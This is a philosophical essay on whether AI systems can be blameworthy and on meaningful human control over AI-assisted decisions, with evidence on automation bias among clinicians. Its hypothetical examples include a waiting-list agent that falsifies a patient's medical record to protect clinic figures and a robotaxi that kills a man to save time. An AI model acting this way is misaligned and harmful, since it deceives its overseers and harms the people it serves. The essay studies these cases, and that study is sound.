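List argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on both. For example, we can explain why a man goes to the kitchen by saying that he wants tea and believes there is some there. Economists explain what firms do in the same way, and scholars of international relations do so for states. List thinks that if our best explanations of firms and states have to include such beliefs and goals, we have reason to accept that firms and states really have them, just as we accept that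 gravity is real because explanations in physics require it. The people who happen to be walking down a street are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

List cites mathematical results showing that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, which counts against the objection that a company's decisions are just the decisions of the people in it. Suppose the clinic has three directors and a rule that it will buy an AI system only if the system is accurate, the price is fair and the staff are ready for it. One director doubts the accuracy, another the price and the third the staff's readiness, but each is satisfied on the other two points. They vote on each point separately, and all three pass by two votes to one. The clinic therefore buys the system under its own rule, although every director thinks that one of the conditions has not been met. The directors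 are still answerable for using this procedure and accepting its result, but none of them judged that all three conditions were met.

Animals are agents but are not morally responsible, so List adds three conditions for responsibility. A responsible agent can judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond properly to those judgements, has the information it needs to do this, and has control over what it chooses. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions. Its staff supply information, its managers can change what it does, and it may have an ethics committee whose judgements it follows. Outsiders can challenge the company's decisions and get a reasoned answer. List therefore thinks that holding the ferry company itself responsible could have avoided a responsibility gap after the Channel ferry disaster.

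If he is right, humans are not the only beings that can be responsible, whether or not machines can be. Porter and colleagues can resist this conclusion because they trace an institution's moral agency back to its members. But they then have to identify which members were responsible for a failure like the ferry company's, and the courts could not do that.

The scan reader does not meet List's first condition, because it makes no moral judgements. The waiting-list agent comes closer. It had the information and could choose among the actions its permissions allowed. It also gives the correct answer when asked whether falsifying a medical record is wrong, but it falsified one. A clerk who did the same would be to blame, because she is normally able to avoid doing what she knows is wrong. It is much less clear whether the agent has this ability or only produces the right words. List thought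 that the systems of his time did not yet meet the conditions, and the evidence about models' moral competence and self-knowledge suggests that current ones still fall short.

He describes two ways to build a machine that meets them. Engineers could write moral rules into it, which are easier to check but very hard to state completely. Or they could train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may bring its judgement closer to a human's but makes its behaviour harder to verify in advance.

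The comparison with companies has a weakness, because a company's ethics committee consists of people who can feel and who understand moral reasons. Someone who agrees with Véliz can therefore accept that companies are responsible and still deny that machines could be. List replies that responsibility depends on whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. This reply assumes that a machine without feelings could respond to moral reasons, which Véliz denies.

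### Is following the rules enough?

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines moral agency without reference to minds. It counts something as an agent if it reacts to its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can be good or evil, as judged by a threshold. For example, if the threshold is that no urgent patient may wait more than fourteen days, an agent managing a waiting list is morally good if it always keeps to this limit and evil if it exceeds it for even one urgent patient. Animals and organisations can be moral agents in the same sense.

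Floridi and Sanders do not claim that such an agent is responsible for the evil it does. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already means calling it responsible. This disagreement is mostly about words. Floridi and Sanders's definition could help an inspector decide which system to switch off, but it gives the woman whose biopsy was cancelled no reason to blame the agent.

Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that some possible robots would be responsible. Gogoshin points out that we see what others do but not their motives, so we may praise a man for helping a stranger when he only wanted to impress his friends. Blame, on this account, changes behavior largely because it is unpleasant. A man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house, because he wants to watch the end of a match, learns that broken promises make friends resentful, which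 isn't the same as learning why he should keep his word. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of praise and blame require only that people can reliably follow moral rules. A robot that could do this would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community, the group of those who can hold each other to moral demands.

This membership would be limited and would not by itself give the robot the rights that people have because they can feel. Gogoshin also accepts that the robot would lack moral autonomy, the ability to act for the sake of moral reasons. It also could not feel guilt, so blaming it might leave victims dissatisfied. But reinforcement learning could let it adjust to people's disapproval, and institutions could make amends on its behalf, as they might for people who cannot do so themselves.

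People do care about motives, though, even if they can't see them. If the stranger finds out why the man helped, he will probably withdraw some of his praise. Gogoshin's standard also makes responsibility depend on the capacity to follow moral rules reliably, and Gogoshin thinks that adults who constantly break them lack this capacity. Strangely, a habitual swindler would then be less responsible for his frauds than an honest woman would be for her only one. A waiting-list agent that falsified records every day would not be responsible for any of the falsifications.

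Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, simply assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame and asks whether blame does enough good to be worth preserving, given the harm it does to people.

### Today's systems and possible ones

None of these philosophers argues that a system in use today deserves blame. They disagree much more about future systems. Keshet's conclusion covers systems that learn by predicting the next word and produce their output by sampling, so it might not apply to a machine built on other principles. Véliz's covers any machine that cannot feel, however capable. She allows that machines might one day have feelings, though perhaps only if they have bodies. Sparrow doubts that a machine will ever suffer in the way he requires, but he doesn't try to prove it. List thinks a machine could in principle meet all his conditions. That leaves open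 whether its training by people would excuse it.

Fenoglio argues that greater ability could never by itself make a machine accountable, because accountability is a position among others who can challenge what you say, impose sanctions on you and stop relying on your word. If the waiting-list agent promises the woman that this won't happen again, the promise is worth something only if the clinic stands behind it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

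This account is plausible for accountability, which depends on what other people may demand, but it works less well for blameworthiness. A hermit who murders a lost traveller is to blame even if nobody ever finds out and he belongs to no community that could punish him. So a machine could be to blame before any institution recognised it, provided it had whatever makes the hermit blameworthy, and no institution could make it blameworthy if it didn't.

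Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* that even if developers built moral agents without consciousness, there would be grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions, because such machines would differ from people in their moral status and in what they can feel. The clinic might therefore have good reason to let a person decide whose biopsy to delay, even if the machine could deserve blame for choosing badly.

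## Would being trained by people excuse a system that had those capacities?

Suppose a future waiting-list agent has every capacity philosophers have asked for. It is conscious, can feel guilt, and understands why falsifying a patient's record is wrong. It cancels the woman's biopsy and falsifies her record anyway, because its training left it caring more about the clinic's figures than about her. A clerk who did this could not excuse himself by saying his parents had raised him to care about figures. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that the machine would have an excuse, because its character is a product of engineering.

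### Ann and Beth

Philosophers who deny that machines can be responsible usually pick a capacity, such as consciousness, and point out that machines lack it. Hakli and Mäkelä think this strategy is weak because engineers can promise to build the missing capacity into the next generation. They therefore assume, for the sake of argument, a machine with all the required capacities, including the ability to reflect on its values and adopt the ones with the best reasons behind them. They say its responsibility depends on how it came to have these capacities.

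The idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now loves long days in the office, and when she reflects on her new values, she approves of them just as Ann approves of hers. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, but Beth no longer is. Their minds are alike in every relevant way, so the difference must lie in their histories.

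Unlike Beth before her brainwashing, a new machine has no values to erase. Mele covers this kind of case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. The devil doesn't override anything, but Mele still counts those values as compelled if the agent cannot shed them and did not bring about that inability itself.

A value is practically unsheddable when a person's own psychology keeps her from doing anything that would enable her to shed it or greatly weaken it. A gambler who can't stop wanting to bet may still have a sheddable desire if he can make himself see a therapist. A cult member's devotion to his leader is unsheddable if it is so strong that he could never take a step that might weaken it.

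Hakli and Mäkelä's argument then has five steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on a compelled value.
3. Any machine needs some built-in value, or it would have no motive to do anything, even to learn.
4. The machine cannot shed that value.
5. The machine is therefore not responsible for actions that stem from it.

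### Does a reward function count as a value?

The third and fourth steps look weaker for a machine that learns, since it may behave in ways that surprise its designers. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that learning needs a goal. In reinforcement learning, the goal comes from the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. They count this function as one of the robot's values because we can explain what the robot does by saying that it wants a high score. The designers chose the function and the robot cannot get rid of it, so whatever the robot learns stems from a compelled value.

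This may describe some robots well, but it doesn't fit the waiting-list agent. Its reward function was part of the training program, and the developer released the agent without it. The agent may have come to care about short waiting times without caring about scores, much as a child who got sweets for tidying her room can grow up to like tidy rooms and forget the sweets. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that training compels these values too, but they would then have to show that the agent cannot give them up, which doesn't follow from the fact that learning needs a goal.

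### Genes and upbringing

People did not choose their genes or their parents either, so the argument seems to excuse everyone. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside influences shape everybody, but responsibility depends on the kind of influence. They imagine the son of a tyrannical soldier, who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy and, through a long crisis, gives up nearly all his beliefs and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing left him able to reject what it had taught him. They doubt that anyone could imagine the same story about a robot.

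Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that their reply answers the wrong critic. The reply explains why being shaped by outside causes does not excuse everyone, but a critic can accept that and still ask what makes being designed worse than the way ordinary people come to be who they are.

Hakli and Mäkelä add that a compelled value need not come from another agent, which makes the question harder for them because evolution can then compel values too. Many mothers could not stop loving their children, or bring themselves to try, and they did not bring this about themselves. But a mother who frames an innocent neighbour to keep her son out of prison is still to blame, because she knows the neighbour is innocent and could have acted on her sense of justice instead. The second step of the argument therefore seems too strong. Perhaps a compelled value excuses someone only if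 nothing else in their character could have held it in check. The imagined waiting-list agent understands why falsifying records is wrong and can feel guilty about it, so its training may not excuse it either.

Parents give reasons, which a child can reject, whereas training adjusts a model's internal numbers whether or not the model would agree. In this respect, training resembles Beth's brainwashing. But children also learn their first language and first idea of fairness without being persuaded or agreeing to them. The more important difference may be how closely someone else controls the result.

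In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr describe four cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom that vary this control. In each, a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason selfishly just before he decides. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that teaches him to think this way. In the fourth, nobody manipulates him, but he lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them. Michael McKenna reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that an open-minded person should be undecided about the fourth case and therefore about the first.

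Training on human text looks most like the third case, because the people who wrote the text had no plan for the model. Training on ratings is closer to the second, because the developer keeps adjusting the model until it behaves like the particular character they have in mind. But the developer has much less exact control than the neuroscientists do, and nobody at the company wanted an agent that falsifies records.

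### A goddess plans a life

Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories place much stricter limits on how to design them. The argument draws on "design cases", in which someone plans an agent before it exists.

The best known is Mele's zygote case. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman, and it becomes Ernie. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over and does what Diana planned. Mele, quoted in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, describes Ernie as mentally healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating, with no relevant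 compelled attitudes.

Mele's argument from this case has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about. The second is that his zygote does not differ significantly from any other zygote in a deterministic universe. It follows that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. The argument is directed against compatibilism, the view that people could be responsible even if determinism were true. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines four readings of the argument and concludes that none threatens compatibilism. Schlosser rejects the second premise. Hakli and Mäkelä need a similar reply, because they want to excuse designed machines without excusing everyone else.

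Philosophers who think Ernie is responsible give what McKenna calls a hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that only a person's present state of mind matters, so a manipulator could create a free agent. On this view, a machine could be responsible if its developer gave it the right capacities and made sure that its actions fit the values it endorses, even if the developer chose those values. Another of Mele's cases raises a problem for this view. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but part of him was against it. He set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty, and he succeeded. He now kills people and enjoys it. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists give her Chuck's values while she sleeps. The next day she kills a neighbour. If only the present matters, Sally is as much to blame as Chuck, which is hard to believe.

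John Martin Fischer avoids this by distinguishing the two kinds of case. Sally has an excuse because others interfered with a mind that was already working, but Ernie doesn't, because his way of making decisions was his own from the start. Gudmunsen's 2023 thesis notes that Mele, too, thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. If Ernie can be responsible, being designed is not enough to excuse an agent, and whether a designed agent has an excuse depends on whether it has values it cannot give up.

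On Fischer's view, a developer could choose a machine's values, but only before the machine could govern itself, and would then have to leave them alone. Language models don't fit this easily, because developers usually train them on text first and on ratings afterwards. If a model already had the relevant capacities after the first stage, the second would begin to resemble what happened to Sally. A developer could reply that a model trained only on text has no settled character to override, since it can write as a saint or as a swindler. That reply would not cover a developer that retrained the agent after years of use, so correcting a dangerous machine might give it an excuse for whatever it did next.

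On a soft-line reply, Ernie is not responsible because something sets him apart from ordinary people. Gudmunsen proposes in a thesis that an agent has an excuse for an action when its "causal source", the cause most reliably connected with it across different circumstances, is another agent's action. Diana is the source of Ernie's action. Parents are usually not the source of their child's actions, because they don't choose the child's genes and upbringing accounts for only some of what people do. Designers usually are the source of what their machines do, so Gudmunsen concludes that no machine built by ordinary machine-learning methods is responsible, and recommends letting artificial agents evolve so that natural selection, not a designer, shapes their motives. Of the three replies, this one requires the most of developers, who would have to give up much of the control that makes a machine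 useful and safe.

The soft-line reply also has an odd result. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who undergoes the same change as Sally, but from an electromagnetic storm. Gudmunsen's rule would not excuse her, since no agent caused the change, and the thesis accepts this verdict in a similar case. But Natalie had no more say in the change than Sally did. The rule could also make a machine more responsible because its developer was careless. If the developer deliberately trained the waiting-list agent to falsify records, the agent would have an excuse. If the agent learned to do so through an accident in training that no choice of the developer's reliably produced, the developer might not be the causal source, and the agent might have no excuse. It is hard to see why the agent should deserve more blame in the second case, when it had no more control over its training.

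Gudmunsen therefore seems right to claim in the 2025 paper that no mainstream theory makes a responsible designed agent impossible. The claim is about what somebody could build, and under the stricter theories nobody has come close to building such an agent.

### How much design is too much?

Someone could accept that design works like hidden manipulation and still think a light enough design leaves room for responsibility. On the manipulation view, a machine's makers influence both the options it considers and the values it uses to choose between them, without its knowledge. A machine that rewrites its own code is still under their influence, because it uses the values they gave it to decide what to rewrite. Random choices don't remove that influence either, because the makers also decided that the machine should follow them.

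Companies have founders and charters, so they are designed too. But a company's members bring values from outside the design and can use them to rewrite its charter. The waiting-list agent has users and developers who can change it, but their judgement is not part of the agent's. Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion about companies. They think blaming the company itself would be unfair because it depends on its members for everything it does.

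Manipulation comes in degrees, though. A developer might give a robot only the general aim of learning to live well among people and let it learn the rest from those it meets. If the robot cheated one of them ten years later, its makers' influence would look more like parenting than brainwashing. Nobody has said exactly how little a developer would have to specify for this to be true. Requiring a machine to escape its original values completely is also too strict, because people cannot do that either. The soldier's son presumably rejected the army because he already felt uneasy about suffering. He needed some value to begin from, and a machine would too.

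### Can a trained model change its own values?

A model trained on human text can draw on arguments against nearly any value it might have, because the people who wrote the text disagreed about almost everything. Suppose the patient convinces the imagined waiting-list agent that her biopsy matters more than the clinic's figures, and it restores her appointment. The agent has then changed its priorities by reasoning. But the conversation doesn't alter its internal numbers, so it starts the next one with its old priorities.

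The agent could write itself a note and read it every morning. A man who could not form new memories might reform himself in the same way, and he would deserve credit for it. But the clinic can delete the agent's notes, and changing its internal numbers requires more training. The developer normally decides whether to train it further and what the training will reward.

This does not quite make the agent's values unsheddable in Mele's sense, because his definition concerns obstacles in an agent's own psychology, and this obstacle is partly a lack of permission. If a prisoner wants therapy for his violent temper but his guards won't allow it, the temper is still sheddable. Likewise, an agent that wanted different priorities and asked for further training would differ from one that could never want them. If the developer refused, the agent would have a good excuse for keeping its old priorities,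 though perhaps not for acting on them when it knew better.

Training on ratings could also remove the agent's wish to change. If raters mark down every answer in which the agent questions the clinic's target, it may stop questioning the target. It would then be much like Beth, whose brainwashers erased her competing values so that she approved of the ones that remained. A developer that wanted a responsible machine would have to preserve its ability to criticise what it had learned. The developer might reasonably hesitate, because this ability would let the machine reject good values as well as bad ones.

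Gudmunsen's thesis raises another doubt about values learned from text and ratings. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether she should. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says it is wrong, and she believes her friend. Many philosophers think Eleanor lacks something, either an understanding of why it is wrong or a belief that is really her own. The thesis suggests that a system trained on feedback defers to its supervisors in much the same way. This is a plausible worry about current systems. But children learn their first moral beliefs from what adults say, and philosophers who object to Eleanor usually make an exception for them. The imagined agent, which understands why falsifying records is wrong, would no longer need to defer as a child does.

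### A ruthless taxi

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that for one kind of blame, an agent's history makes no difference. They imagine a self-driving taxi called Tesber, whose only goal on the road is profit. One night a man is lying in a narrow lane. Tesber cannot drive around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so it runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reason would be ruthless. If a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him that way, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of Tesber, so people can judge it ruthless and disapprove of what it does, whoever programmed it.

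They are right that explaining why someone is cruel does not make him kind. But their kind of blame is only a negative judgement and disapproval. It does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, and they accept that manipulation may rule out deserved punishment. Hakli and Mäkelä could agree that Tesber is ruthless and still deny that it is responsible in their sense. The dead man's family would probably think the judgement true but want much more than that.

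### Who is to blame if the machine has an excuse?

Even if training excuses the machine, the blame does not necessarily pass to whoever trained it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* takes the view that responsibility belongs to the people who design a system and delegate decisions to it. The story of Ann and Beth seems to support this view, because the dean is so obviously at fault. But he is at fault because he knew what he was doing to Beth and had no right to do it, whereas the waiting-list agent's developer may have tried hard to make it honest.

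Other manipulation cases have no guilty party. Nobody caused the storm that changed Natalie. De Marco and Cyr also mention a version of the zygote case in which Diana is completely insane and so not responsible either. If Ernie has an excuse in the original story, he also has it in this one, and his excuse doesn't make anyone else blameworthy.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, observe that people who hand decisions to learning machines give up both control and knowledge. They do not claim that the blame passes to humans, since designers, owners and users all seem to fall short of the traditional conditions for responsibility, even as a group. This is probably too generous to developers, who can often foresee the kinds of mistake a system will make. But any blame has to be shown from what they did. The developer is to blame if it never tested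 whether the agent would falsify records under pressure, and the clinic's managers are to blame if they ignored patients' complaints. If everyone took proper care, excusing the machine gives the patient no reason to blame any of them.

Blaming the machine would not excuse the humans. If Diana planned Ernie's life so that he would commit a murder, she is to blame for it even if he is too. Someone who excuses the machine by arguing that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible must also excuse its developer if our universe is deterministic.

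## When a person has the final say, who is really deciding?

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions often promise that a person will have the final say. In the missed-tumour case, that person was the radiologist, who had thirty seconds per scan. If she would have signed nearly anything the system drafted, her review gave the patient little protection, even though the hospital kept its promise. Philosophers say such a reviewer has the formal power to approve but lacks meaningful human control, which is control good enough for others to fairly hold her responsible.

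### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people must keep control over the use of force, but nobody had worked out in detail what this required. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has hardly any control over the shots, despite taking part in every one. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They adapted the conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions, and they apply them to the whole arrangement of people and machines that produces a decision.

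The first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that if the facts or reasons were different, the result would change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The scan reader failed in the same way with the new pacemaker. The woman's obvious tumour was a strong reason to call her back, but the system would have marked her scan clear with or without it. A radiologist who examined the scan properly could have made up for this, and the clinic's procedure as a whole would then have tracked the reason even though the system didn't.

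The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect people, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. The same person must understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders know they are responsible but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen in a hospital if an engineer knows that the system does badly on dense breast tissue but assumes the radiologists will catch its mistakes, while the radiologist knows she is responsible for the report she signs but assumes the engineers tested the system on patients like hers.

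Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. A commander can control a weapon by choosing carefully where and when to use it. Appointing an approver doesn't satisfy the conditions by itself, either. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that a company does not satisfy the tracing condition just by declaring the safety driver of a self-driving car responsible for it. The driver also needs suitable training and a car that lets her act on that responsibility.

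Kozlovski's main criticism concerns tracking. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. In such cases the reasons don't settle the choice, so telling a system to follow them isn't enough. The threshold for the scan reader may be a case like this, since reasonable people could disagree about whether finding three more tumours is worth calling back 500 more healthy women. The system will still either flag each patient or not. This seems to me less a refutation of the two conditions than a reason for someone to choose the threshold openly and defend it, rather than leave it unnoticed at a default setting.

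### What a reviewer needs

To have this kind of control, a reviewer needs enough time, competence, information that doesn't come from the system, and the authority to refuse without being punished.

The person with the final say needs time to examine the evidence, not just the AI's verdict. How much time depends on the task. A radiologist may spot an obvious abnormality on a scan in a few seconds, but might need five minutes to find a faint tumour.

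Independent information matters because a reviewer who sees only the recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive whose company gives him an accredited hiring system. The system recommends rejecting April because of a hidden bias against Black women, and Herbert, who can't see its reasoning, rejects her. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't even answerable for the discrimination, because he can only pass on the system's verdict. This conclusion goes too far, because April can still ask him why he relied on a verdict he couldn't check. But Herbert would have been much better able to disagree with the system if he had assessed her application himself before seeing the recommendation.

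Competence includes knowing the system's weaknesses as well as the job, and it can decline. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that automating part of a task can erode people's skills and make the rest of the task harder. For example, a radiologist who spends five years confirming scans that a good system has marked clear will see very few tumours.

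A reviewer needs more than a "reject" button to have real authority over a decision. Suppose the hospital requires a written justification only when a reviewer disagrees with the system. If writing it takes two minutes, she falls four scans behind each time she objects. If her manager also counts her objections as delays, she will learn to object only when she is certain. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar danger for people who supervise swarms of rescue drones. They may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

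A reviewer has some duty to check whether she has these things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and that designers must make such checks possible. By this reasoning, a radiologist who knows that thirty seconds is too short should complain. If she says nothing and keeps signing, she may share the blame with whoever set the schedule, though she deserves less of it if junior doctors who complain lose their jobs.

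### A thousand recommendations in a day

Requiring a person's signature may do little to reduce errors. Suppose a reviewer has to sign off on 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 28.8 seconds for each if she never takes a break. The system is wrong on 50 of them. She catches 20 of those errors but wrongly overturns 19 correct recommendations, so 49 of the 1,000 decisions she signs are wrong, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed them.

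She wasn't especially careless. She caught 40 percent of the system's errors and overturned only 2 percent of its correct recommendations. But there were nineteen correct recommendations for every wrong one, so a low rate of mistaken objections cancelled out a much higher rate of catches. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that she overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

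*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, *c* must be more than nineteen times *f* for her to help. Her *c* was twenty times her *f*, so she only just helped.

If the system improves, the same reviewer can do more harm than good. If the system is wrong on only 10 cases in 1,000 and her rates don't change, she catches 4 errors and introduces about 20, so the day ends with about 26 errors instead of 10.

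But counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 20 errors she caught were missed tumours and the 19 she introduced were unnecessary call-backs. In training, the engineers treated one missed tumour as being as bad as twenty false alarms. By that weighting, she prevented harm equal to 400 false alarms and caused harm equal to 19, so the hospital should keep her. If she had instead dismissed 19 correct warnings, 19 women with tumours would have been wrongly reassured.

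The hospital could also have her spend eight seconds on each of 900 routine scans, which would leave six hours for the other 100, or 3.6 minutes each. This works only if someone can tell which 100 need attention. The system's own scores would be a poor way to find the pacemaker error, because the system gave that scan a low score and would have put it among the routine ones.

The hospital can't tell from signatures alone which kind of reviewer it has. It would have to measure how many errors she catches, for example by mixing in old scans whose outcomes it already knows.

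### Doctors who received wrong advice

Reviewers miss errors both because they are short of time and because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green explains that this bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to use recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three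 of the cases. About 70 percent of the participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Specialists scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. These physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about twenty-six times as long as the reviewer in the calculation, and they knew from their training that such systems make mistakes.

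The trial doesn't quite isolate automation bias, because it had no group that worked without AI. The physicians given flawed advice also went without good advice on three cases, which may explain some of the gap. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made participants less accurate than they were on their own.

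An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, most closely resembles the case of the missed tumour. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a good screening system, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic.

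### When final approval helps

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a system's answer with the medical sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

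This is good evidence that advice can help doctors, but weaker evidence that doctors improve on the advice. Based on the study's counts, the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the system was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. If they had copied the system every time, they would have scored about five percentage points higher. This resembles the reviewer's day, except that mistaken disagreements clearly outnumbered useful ones.

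When a physician was right and the system wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought none of the system's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought one did. This doesn't prove that the sources misled anyone, because a physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. But a hospital shouldn't assume that showing reviewers the evidence will make them more sceptical. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

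*AI Consilium* also reviews three randomised trials that compared doctors who used a language model with doctors who used ordinary resources. In the first, the model made no significant difference to their diagnoses. In the second, doctors with the model made better treatment decisions but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, doctors with the model made better diagnoses. None of the three showed that a doctor with a model reliably does better than the model alone.

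Telling reviewers when to be suspicious seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and a traffic light for each case based on how accurate three models from different families rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The lights gave them information from outside the system they were checking, but it came from other AI models, so an error that all the models share would get a green light.

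Some studies found little automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. But the system was wrong only 120 times, so it had few chances to mislead them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that doctors wrote similar notes whether or not they had the chatbot's report, which suggests that they weren't copying it. But those doctors could question and examine the patient, while a reviewer who has only a scan and a draft report has much less information to check the system's opinion against.

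Another common recommendation is to form an opinion before seeing the advice, and Green cites evidence that this can help. But it isn't complete protection, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up right answers they had already written down.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

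Much of this evidence comes from policing and the courts. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often override the recommendations of risk-assessment programs, but mostly in harmful ways. They detain people the program recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

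Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score from a program called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there's no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough. An agency can likewise advertise its algorithm as more accurate than people and then, when it fails, point to the people who were supposed to check it, who may end up taking the blame for a system they didn't choose.

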